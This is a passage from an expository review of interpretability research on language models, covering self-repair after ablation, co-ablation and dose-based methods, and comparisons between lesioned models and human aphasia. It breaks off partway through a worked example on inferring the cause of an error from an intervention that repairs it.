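Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair when ablated. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect was not clearly related to how much ablation hurt the model's performance.

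Self-repair even occurred where no later component could respond. In Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP in the last layer work in parallel, so nothing comes after those heads except the final normalisation step, called LayerNorm. This step divides the residual stream by a scale factor S that reflects its overall size. If an ablation changes the factor to S′ and no other component responds, the correct score changes by

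Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. This is less than half the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its behavior.

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shrink the stream. Removing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M shrank the stream on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across many layers, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda warn that the 30% figure is only a rough guide, because self-repair is hard to express as a fraction.

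They also traced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the ablation lowers the score by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important one offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where self-repair was greatest, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors more than 16% of the time.

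Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They also suggested why it might arise even if nothing prepared the model for damage. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream's estimate of the answer to reduce the remaining error. A later head that can copy the right name would then do so only when an earlier head hasn't, as happens when the earlier head is ablated.

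Backup name movers reportedly copy names in other kinds of text, which supports the hypothesis. They also begin to copy names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the hypothesis can't cover every kind of head.

### Removing components together

Single ablations can miss how one component compensates for another. Suppose component A adds 3 units to the right answer's score, and component B adds nothing while A is active but 2 units when A is ablated. Ablating A alone then lowers the score by only 1 unit, and ablating B alone doesn't change it.

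| Removed | A adds | B adds | Total | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The drops in performance from removing A and B separately add up to 1 unit, but removing both together causes a drop of 3. The 2-unit difference is the interaction between A and B, which testing one component at a time cannot detect.

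The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the 3 units between A and B. We start with neither component, add them one at a time in every possible order, and average what each contributes. If A comes first, A contributes 3 and B then contributes 0. If B comes first, B contributes 2 and A then contributes 1. The Shapley values are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for A and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for B.

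These Shapley values divide credit for the whole output between A and B, allowing for the possibility that either might be missing. A's value of 2 differs from both its contribution in the intact model, where it supplies all 3 units, and the damage from removing it, which is 1. The mechanism can't be inferred from the values either, because they would still be 2 and 1 if A always added 2 and B always added 1, with neither compensating for the other.

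Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of the components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Wang and colleagues could therefore test only samples of subsets when they checked their circuit for completeness. Testing every pair of the 144 heads takes far fewer tests, 10,296, but it would miss a function that three heads can each perform alone.

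In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this search by starting from components that researchers already consider important. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the known group present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the example, removing B has no effect while A is present but causes a drop of 2 units once A is gone, so B would rank highly. An idle component would have no effect either way. Gong and colleagues prove that testing one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a component like B from an idle one.

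One test of the method used the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. When the method ranked the other 141 heads, it placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when single ablation was used to rank them.

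Gong and colleagues tested whether any similar damage would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these groups instead, the method scored 40% at finding the backups, which is below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which confirms that these heads carried out the repair.

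The method needs only two ablation tests per candidate, so the number of tests grows linearly with the number of heads. But it can only find backups for a group that someone has already identified.

### Ablation as a dose

Comparing a model with and without a component can't show how later components respond when that component's signal is only weakened. In the example, B might switch on suddenly when A's signal drops below some level, or its contribution might grow steadily as the signal weakens. With A's signal at half strength, B would add 1 unit if it responded steadily, but either 0 or 2 if it switched on suddenly.

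In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They measured the verdict margin, which is the average score of the right answer words minus the average score of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

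Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the neuron's activation with any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. At 0 its value is halfway between the two and favours neither answer. The table gives the doses for a pair of prompts with activations of 1 and 5, so m = 3 and Δ is 4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second.

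| Replacement value v | Dose on the first prompt (activation 1) | Dose on the second prompt (activation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 (a possible dataset mean) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Zeroing the neuron removes the difference in its activation between the two prompts. But it also gives the first prompt one and a half times its normal signal and the second a reversed signal of the same strength, so it doesn't simply remove the signal from either prompt. Li and Janson drew a similar distinction between deleting information and inserting misleading information.

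Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, provided the dataset contains as many true statements as false ones. But the formula divides by Δ, so pairs with similar activations can get very large doses, up to 5.1 in this study. If researchers resample from a balanced set of the same prompts, the dose is about equally likely to be near +1 or near −1. It is near +1 when the donor has the same answer, which changes nothing, and near −1 when the donor has the opposite answer, which reverses the signal.

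Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later neurons and directions respond. They set the core to a dose λ and replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had shifted the core by the same dose in the opposite direction. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the component's contribution, E. They propose that it follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

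Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For one Mistral neuron, own and γ are both about −0.4, so it contributes −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 when the core is neutral, and about 0 when the core's signal is fully reversed. Ablating the core to its neutral point would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.4, which would look like compensation even though the neuron would only be opposing the answer less.

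A counterweight doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact model. In the earlier example, component B contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 0, which fits the line with own = 2 and γ = −2. On this account, A's normal signal constantly suppresses B, and ablating A removes that suppression.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose components without looking at their behaviour, by searching the models' weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of these directions. The researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and reported that 68 directions followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays.

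These 68 only had to have a slope that reliably differed from zero, which is a weaker requirement than a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape separately by predicting the responses at doses of +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but curves through the same three points predicted these new responses considerably better. The evidence therefore supports a smooth response that is only roughly linear.

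The smooth average also counts against a single, sudden switch at the same dose for every prompt. It doesn't show that the response to any one prompt is smooth, because each point is an average over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still rise gradually.

The slopes seem to reflect how training connected the components. Within each model, directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Alignment predicts how steep a slope is, but not its sign.

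Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, swapping the two names to make pairs and using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. One of the backup name movers had the next steepest, at −0.13.

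Two of the other three heads barely responded to the core. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it was also reacting to head 10.7's response. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well, 11.10's response became nearly straight. None of the heads that the core could not influence met the criterion. But when the researchers left out the measurements at a dose of +1, one of those heads did meet it, and two of the later heads no longer did.

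### One pattern and several mechanisms

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. Later components already oppose the core's signal in the intact model, and they stop opposing it when the signal is deleted. This account agrees with Rushing and Nanda's on much of the evidence, although the two seem to conflict. Anti-erasure neurons and the copy-suppression head both oppose the signal in this way. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found may also come from resampling, since each piece of replacement text changes the signal by a different amount.

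However, components can share a negative slope and still work in different ways. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads and backup heads both compensate when the name movers are removed, but McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppression heads then attend less to the name, while the backup heads attend more.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difference in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one by one, copy suppression fell almost to zero and the backup heads contributed more. The researchers then left the retrieval heads running but removed their direct contribution from the input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads' contribution still rose, as we would expect if they directly oppose the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads' contribution did not rise, so their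 response must depend on some other route.

The two sides also disagree about how much normalisation compensates. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The second figure doesn't refute the first, because Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of whole heads with their output on unrelated text, whereas Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two neurons towards their values on a nearly identical prompt, which probably changes the size of the residual stream less.

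Much compensation therefore seems to come from connections that are already active, as the dose account holds, and several mechanisms seem to produce it, as Rushing and Nanda argue. Apart from the small test on GPT-2, the evidence for the dose account covers only one task and one token position, and the researchers chose directions with readable labels, which may not be typical. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and +1 and levels off beyond that range, where zero ablation often falls. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their results don't rule this out.

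### What a null result means

Suppose a researcher ablates a component and the answer doesn't change. The table gives four possible explanations, using a contribution of 3 units.

| The ablated component | Its direct effect | What a later component adds, before and after | Cost of removing both, compared with removing only the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is idle | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Has a complete backup | 3 | 0, then 3 | 3 |
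| Has its output erased | 3 | −3, then 0 | 3 |
| Is itself a dormant backup | 0 | Not applicable | 3 |

The total effect is zero in all four cases. This null result shows that the model can produce the same measured output without the component, on the tested inputs and with the chosen replacement value. That is enough if the researcher only wants to know whether removing the component will disable a behaviour, because the other components can also compensate when the model is in use.

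If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, the intact model may still use that component. The component may be idle, a later component may compensate for its loss, or a later component may normally erase its contribution. Measuring the component's direct effect on the output would distinguish the idle case from the other two. Comparing the later component's behavior before and after the ablation would then distinguish compensation from erasure, which matters because an erased contribution never reaches the answer. But an idle component looks the same as a dormant backup until researchers also remove the component that the backup replaces. Researchers can't test every group of components, so a claim that a component is idle holds only for the groups they have removed.

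Ablating an important component usually has some measurable effect, because most self-repair is incomplete. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so a search for a circuit will rarely miss them even if ablation greatly underestimates their importance. But the name movers show that compensation can be nearly complete on a narrow task. A search may also discard a moderately important component because later layers compensate well for its removal, and keep a less important one for which they compensate less.

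## Comparing the symptoms that different lesions cause

Compensation makes the size of a loss an unreliable guide to a component's importance, and even an accurate measure of the loss would tell us little about what the component does. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, asked a small Gemma model to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. The model repeated "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over after a lesion to one attention matrix, and just "the" after a lesion to one MLP matrix. A test that marked the descriptions right or wrong might give both lesioned models zero. But the first can still write a relevant, grammatical sentence and seems unable to move on to the next one, while the second has lost nearly everything. The errors therefore narrow down what each lesion removed, even if the scores are the same.

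### A table of lesions and tasks

A researcher can compare several lesions by testing each one on several tasks and putting the drops in accuracy in a table. The numbers here are invented and are in percentage points.

| | Verb agreement | Facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Lesion 2 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Lesion 3 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Lesion 4 | 38 | 33 | 41 |

Lesions 1 to 3 each damage mainly one task, which puts the large numbers on the diagonal. We would expect this pattern if the model had a specialised part for each task. Lesion 4 damages every task, so it may have removed a resource that all three share, or it may have broken the model.

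Selection can exaggerate a diagonal, so lesions that a researcher chose for their large effects need a second test on new questions.

Lesions can also differ in severity, as a smaller example shows.

| | Verb agreement | Facts | Agreement's share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion P | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Lesion Q | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Lesion R | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Q's losses are exactly half of P's, so Q could be the same injury at half strength. A standard statistical test might still show that the two lesions affect the tasks differently, because the gap between the tasks is 30 points for P and 15 for Q. P and R are harder to explain as one injury at different strengths, because P does more harm to agreement and R does more harm to facts, which is the crossover that Shallice required of two patients.

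The crossover also doesn't depend on the tasks' relative difficulty. Suppose the facts test is so easy that it registers only half the damage. Doubling that column gives P a loss of 20 and R a loss of 60, so R still does more damage on facts. The shares in the last column are less robust, because a mild lesion may not affect one task at all if the damage is below some threshold. Comparing shares works best when the lesions do similar amounts of harm.

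### Weights for one language and weights for three

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, report some lesions that each mainly affected one language and another that affected all of them. They further trained six models from the LLaMA 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on English, Chinese and French, and used the gradients to estimate how much each weight mattered to each language. From these estimates, they identified a shared core of weights that mattered to all three languages and a separate set for each language. They then zeroed the top 1% of each set.

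The study measured how well each model's activations predicted brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language, rather than counting the model's errors. Lesions to the shared core lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60% on average. The language-specific lesions did less harm. In Mistral-8B, the example shown, each one mainly harmed predictions for native speakers of the matching language. English and French lesions also affected predictions for each other's speakers more than for Chinese speakers, which makes sense because English and French are related.

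The bad row is hard to interpret because the core lesion severely damaged the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 150,000, the size of the vocabulary, so the damaged model did far worse than guessing. Cui and colleagues included lesions to random weights as a control but concede that this doesn't fully rule out general damage. They propose comparing lesions that harm the model's language ability equally.

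The diagonal is better evidence because the language-specific lesions left the models largely working. It shows that some weights matter more to one language than to the others. But the researchers had selected those weights for that property, so the diagonal doesn't show that the model divides neatly into a part for each language.

A lesion can also make a model worse on every measure without disabling it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and models on everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. They looked for attention heads that respond to changes in irrelevant content, such as from "painting" to "mountain", and heads that respond to changes in the relation that matters, such as from "north" to "south". Ablating the content-sensitive heads made the model's pattern of errors less like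 people's. Ablating the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than ablating random ones.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the content-sensitive heads make the models' reasoning human-like. But ablating those heads also lowered accuracy more than the other ablations did, so the heads might just matter more to the task in general. To rule that out, researchers would need to find something that ablating the relation-sensitive heads harms more than ablating the content-sensitive heads does.

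### Symptom profiles of seven weight matrices

Roll and colleagues used symptoms instead of tasks as the columns. They took five versions of models with about a billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, and damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Of the seven kinds of matrix, four belong to attention (query, key, value and output) and three belong to the MLP layers, which the paper calls feed-forward (gate, up and down). In these models, the gate and up matrices both read from the residual stream, the layer combines their results, and the down matrix turns the combination into the vector that the layer adds back to the stream. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix's weights, chosen at random.

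Each damaged model answered 20 prompts that tested connected writing, comprehension and repetition, always choosing the highest-scoring next token. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked every answer for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, and the battery adapts a clinical test for it to written text. The symptoms include unclear meaning, invented words, missing function words and false starts. In total, Gemini scored 112,426 outputs from 2,528 lesions.

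MLP and attention lesions caused similar amounts of damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions, with averages of 1.45 and 1.35 symptoms per output.

To compare the kinds of damage, Roll and colleagues calculated symptom profiles, which list how often each symptom occurred. They compared MLP and attention lesions only within the same model, layer and severity, and measured the distance between the average profiles:

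distance = √( Σₛ (Fₛ − Aₛ)² )

Here Fₛ and Aₛ are the percentages of outputs with symptom s after MLP and attention lesions. The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.45 to 5.66). Chance differences also push this measure above zero, so the researchers randomly reversed the differences in the matched comparisons to see how large a distance chance would produce. Fewer than one in 1,000 reversals gave a distance as large as the observed one.

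Most of the distance comes from a few symptoms. Unclear meaning was 2.72 points more common after MLP lesions, and this difference contributes more than half of the squared distance. Of the eight largest differences, only those in unclear meaning and false starts remained statistically significant after correction for testing 21 symptoms.

False starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after MLP lesions. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, where Roll and colleagues write that MLP damage makes text vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage disproportionately affects fluency and phonology (the sounds of words).

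The MLP lesions might also simply have been stronger. The table shows how the distance changed under several checks.

| Comparison | Distance between profiles (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 3.73 |
| Adjusted for the overall number of symptoms | 3.21 |
| Lesions matched on length of output | 3.25 |
| Lesions matched on number of symptoms | 4.60 |
| Without repetition, stereotyped and off-topic symptoms | 3.20 |
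| Only lesions that zeroed the whole matrix | 8.05 |

These checks make it unlikely that severity explains the whole difference. In two of the models, Roll and colleagues also matched individual lesions by how much they changed the next-token probabilities and the final internal state. The typical distance between matched lesions was 27 points, but much of this distance could be sampling noise, because each profile rests on about 20 prompts. If answers varied independently, two lesions with identical underlying symptom rates could differ by about 25 points from the three most common symptoms alone.

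The difference between MLP and attention lesions therefore seems real but small. It had the same direction in all five model versions and for 18 of the 20 prompts, though three model families are too few to establish it for transformers in general. Within attention, query and key lesions had similar profiles, as did value and output lesions. Roll and colleagues speculate that this reflects the division between which positions a head attends to and what information it moves.

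### Depth, model size and training

Lesions in early layers caused most of the semantic and syntactic symptoms. Missing word endings and missing function words, for example, were most common after damage to the very first layers. Phonological symptoms and several fluency symptoms peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the model, and lesions past about 70% of the way had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers, being closer to the output, may handle the mechanics of putting meaning into words.

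The late peak is weak evidence for this. The map of depth scales each symptom to its own maximum, which hides how rare some symptoms are, and the average phonological symptom occurred in only about 0.2% of outputs. The early peak also has a simpler explanation. Every later layer receives the damaged residual stream, so an early lesion can disrupt functions that the early layers don't perform.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and those to pairs of components had minimal effects. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with about 2% for key matrices. Larger models may have more components that can compensate for damage, as in the self-repair experiments, but this test was too limited to confirm it.

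Instruction-tuned models showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, although their symptom profiles were similar. Some of the base models' symptoms may not have come from the lesions, since small base models often fall into loops even when intact if they always choose the most likely token. Subtracting the intact models' symptom rates did not remove the contrast between MLP and attention lesions.

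### Can a lesioned model have Broca's aphasia?

Speech in Broca's aphasia is slow and grammatically simple, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. Two studies with the same first author, Yifan Wang, claim to have produced both patterns in language models. Neither study is by the team that traced the indirect-object circuit.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of 64 smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses 8 of them for each token. The researchers overwrote experts with random weights one at a time and ranked them by how much this harmed performance on tests of grammar and of meaning. They report that damaging the experts most important for grammar made the output resemble Broca's aphasia, while damaging those most important for meaning made it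 resemble Wernicke's. They also report that retraining the undamaged experts restored much of the lost ability.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia, and ranked experts or groups of neurons by their contribution to that training. They then damaged the top-ranked units in the original models and gave these models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100. Patients who score below 93.8 count as having aphasia. The intact models scored about 94, and targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size.

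This is good evidence that the targeted units matter for the test, but the total score only measures how much the model lost. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions, which may only mean that they did more damage. In OLMo, the two lesions ended with similar scores. Wang, Zheng and colleagues base their case for distinct symptoms on answers to one example question, "How are you today?" After a Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes", and after a Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." A classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of outputs, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models.

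Roll and colleagues compared their lesioned models directly with people by using the same scorer on 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. Of these texts, 1,000 came from each of five groups of patients and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
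| Anomia (trouble finding words) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |

The symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. Roll and colleagues had speech-language pathologists' ratings for 306 human texts and 255 model texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, with correlations above 0.2, but only three pairs did in the model texts. By a fixed rule, 50 of the human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, and none of the model texts did. Rarity probably explains part of this gap, because symptoms that almost never occur can seldom be observed together.

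Roll and colleagues nevertheless accept that some lesions produce symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than to another. An invented example shows how this can be true even when the symptoms don't closely resemble either type.

| | Missing function words | Unclear meaning | Repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient group 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Patient group 2 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Lesioned model | 5% | 10% | 45% |

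The model is 50 points from group 1 and 53 from group 2 by the distance formula above, so a classifier that had to choose would pick group 1. But the two patient groups are only 42 points apart, so they are more like each other than either is like the model. Knowing which group is closest is therefore informative only if we also know how close it is. On the present evidence, lesions can push a model's output towards one human pattern or another without reproducing the disorder.

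### A double dissociation between direction and magnitude

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, claim a double dissociation between the direction and the magnitude (length) of an activation vector. They disturbed one while preserving the other in the residual stream of Pythia-410M, at every token position in eight middle layers.

Both disturbances moved each vector h by the same distance δ, so that their effects could be compared. Changing the magnitude means multiplying h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Changing the direction means rotating h towards a random perpendicular direction by an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²). For example, moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5 lengthens or shortens it by 25%, or rotates it by about 14 degrees.

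They then measured the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model is correct on a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The table gives the results for a distance of 5.

| Disturbance | Increase in loss | Drop in agreement accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 3.76 | 1.6 |
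| Magnitude | 0.70 | 20.4 |

Rotation did more damage in the loss column and rescaling did more in the agreement column, so this is a crossover. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did.

Vardhan and Teja's rotation and rescaling moved the vectors equally far from their normal values only at the point where they were applied. By the last layer, the rotated vectors had moved 3.18 times as far as the rescaled ones. This helps explain why rotation did more harm to the loss, but it can't explain why rescaling did more harm to agreement. If rotation were just a stronger form of the same damage, it should have hurt agreement more too.

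The choice of measures is a bigger problem. Rotation raised the loss from 4.1 to 7.9 (perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600), yet the model still preferred the grammatical sentence 88% of the time. Like the logit difference, the agreement test ignores damage that lowers the scores of both options equally, while loss counts it. The two columns may therefore reflect different ways of scoring the same ability to predict words, rather than separate abilities for language modelling and syntax. A fairer comparison would use sentence pairs to test both agreement and another ability, such as factual knowledge.

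Random rescaling might also disturb the agreement test directly. Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten the vectors. If the model processed one sentence of a pair with longer vectors and the other with shorter ones, the two sentences' probabilities could differ for reasons unrelated to grammar. Applying the same change to both sentences would rule this out.

Direction and magnitude are not separate parts of the model either. Each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so lengthening a vector by 25% barely changes what the next layer computes from it. But the model adds that layer's output to the longer vector, so the output is about a fifth smaller relative to it. Rescaling therefore changes the balance between the outputs of earlier and later layers. Agreement may depend on that balance even if the model doesn't store grammar in the length of its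 vectors.

Vardhan and Teja report that vector length correlates only weakly, at 0.14, with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. They also trace some of the damage from rotation and rescaling to different routes. Restoring the normal attention outputs recovered 28% of the loss caused by rotation and 15% of the loss caused by rescaling. Restoring the normalised vectors recovered 14% and 30% respectively, so most of the damage remained in every case.

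The results replicate poorly in other models. In OPT-1.3B, rotation again raised the loss more than rescaling did, but restoring attention helped more after rescaling. In TinyLlama, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did when the changes were small. Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama's different normalisation method, RMSNorm, caused this reversal. But RMSNorm also cancels changes in length, so that difference alone doesn't explain it.

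### Using a missing stage as the lesion

According to a leading theory, people name a picture by first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes in pictures as well as text, can name a picture but has no stage that assembles sounds. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted that the model's meaning-based errors, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, would occur on the same pictures as patients' errors, but that its sound-based errors, such as "mat" for "cat", would not.

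One study added noise to a model's weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million of the model's attempts to name 175 pictures. It compared these with the answers of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. For each type of response, the study ranked the pictures by how often that type occurred, once for the patients and once for the model, and correlated the two rankings.

| Response | Correlation across pictures |
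|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | 0.32 |
| Real word that sounds like the target | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the target | 0.08 |

As predicted, the last two correlations were not statistically significant. Rarity doesn't explain this, because errors that were real words sounding like the target were more than twice as common as errors related in meaning.

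The two groups are not sharply separated, because the confidence interval for errors related in meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps the one for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26). Similar-sounding nonwords also seem to require a stage that handles sounds, yet they matched the patients. Yang and colleagues had called the prediction for these errors ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict them, but it weakens the claim that the missing stage determines which errors match.

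The design can produce only a single dissociation, because the model always lacks the same stage. The model also differs from patients in other ways. For example, it misidentified pictures of a ball and an iron that patients named easily, apparently because it failed to recognise the objects. A model that does assemble sounds would test the explanation more directly. If it made sound-based errors on the same pictures as patients did, the missing stage would be a much better explanation for LLaVA's failure to match patients' errors.

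### When an AI scorer names the symptom

LLaVA produced errors that a classifier labelled as similar-sounding words, although it has no stage that processes sounds. The label describes how two words are related. In a patient, it also suggests a fault in selecting or assembling sounds, but the model can make the same kind of error without that fault. After one gate lesion, the small Gemma model studied by Roll and colleagues put together pieces of text to call a cutting tool a "kneec". The scorer marked this as a phonemic paraphasia, the clinical term for an error in a word's sounds.

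The high rate of repetition loops in the comparison with patients depends partly on how Roll and colleagues generated the text. When they chose tokens with some randomness and penalised repeated ones, loops after gate lesions in Gemma disappeared, even though the damage to the weights was the same. When they accounted for variation between models and between collections of human speech, the difference between models and patients in the category that includes loops was no longer reliable.

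The scoring adds uncertainty. The scoring method's developers had validated it against expert ratings of 561 texts, and a second AI model agreed with Gemini's ratings 93.6% of the time on a sample of outputs. But the average output had only about 1.4 of the 21 symptoms, so if the agreement figure counts each symptom separately, a scorer that never reported a symptom would agree with Gemini about 93% of the time on typical outputs. Roll and colleagues found that the broad contrast between MLP and attention lesions held with a different scorer, but details of individual symptoms did not. When they kept only the most reliably scored symptoms, the contrast became borderline.

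A fixed list of human symptoms can also miss what is distinctive about a model's failures. Roll and colleagues noticed that gate lesions often reduced the output to punctuation or repeated function words, but the battery's scores did not clearly show this.

A clinical name is more justified when the symptom behaves similarly in patients and models. Researchers can check whether it occurs on the same items, appears alongside the same other symptoms, and responds similarly when the task changes. In picture naming, errors related in meaning occur on the same items in patients and models, but only to a moderate extent. There is much less support for calling the error that produced "kneec" a "phonemic paraphasia".

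## Inferring a cause from an error that an intervention repairs

Intact models also make errors. Several language models, for example, have claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. To find out why, a researcher can change one component at a time until the model answers correctly. The usual inference from such a repair has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The intact model gives the wrong answer.
2. When the researcher changes component C, the model gives the right answer.
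3. Therefore, C caused the error.

Changing C can repair an error that C didn't cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The table shows three ways in which a change to C could repair the answer to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The invented numbers are contributions to the score of 9.8 minus the score of 9.11, so the model answers correctly when their total is above zero.

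| Situation | C adds | The rest adds | Total | C adds after the change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C goes wrong on this question | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
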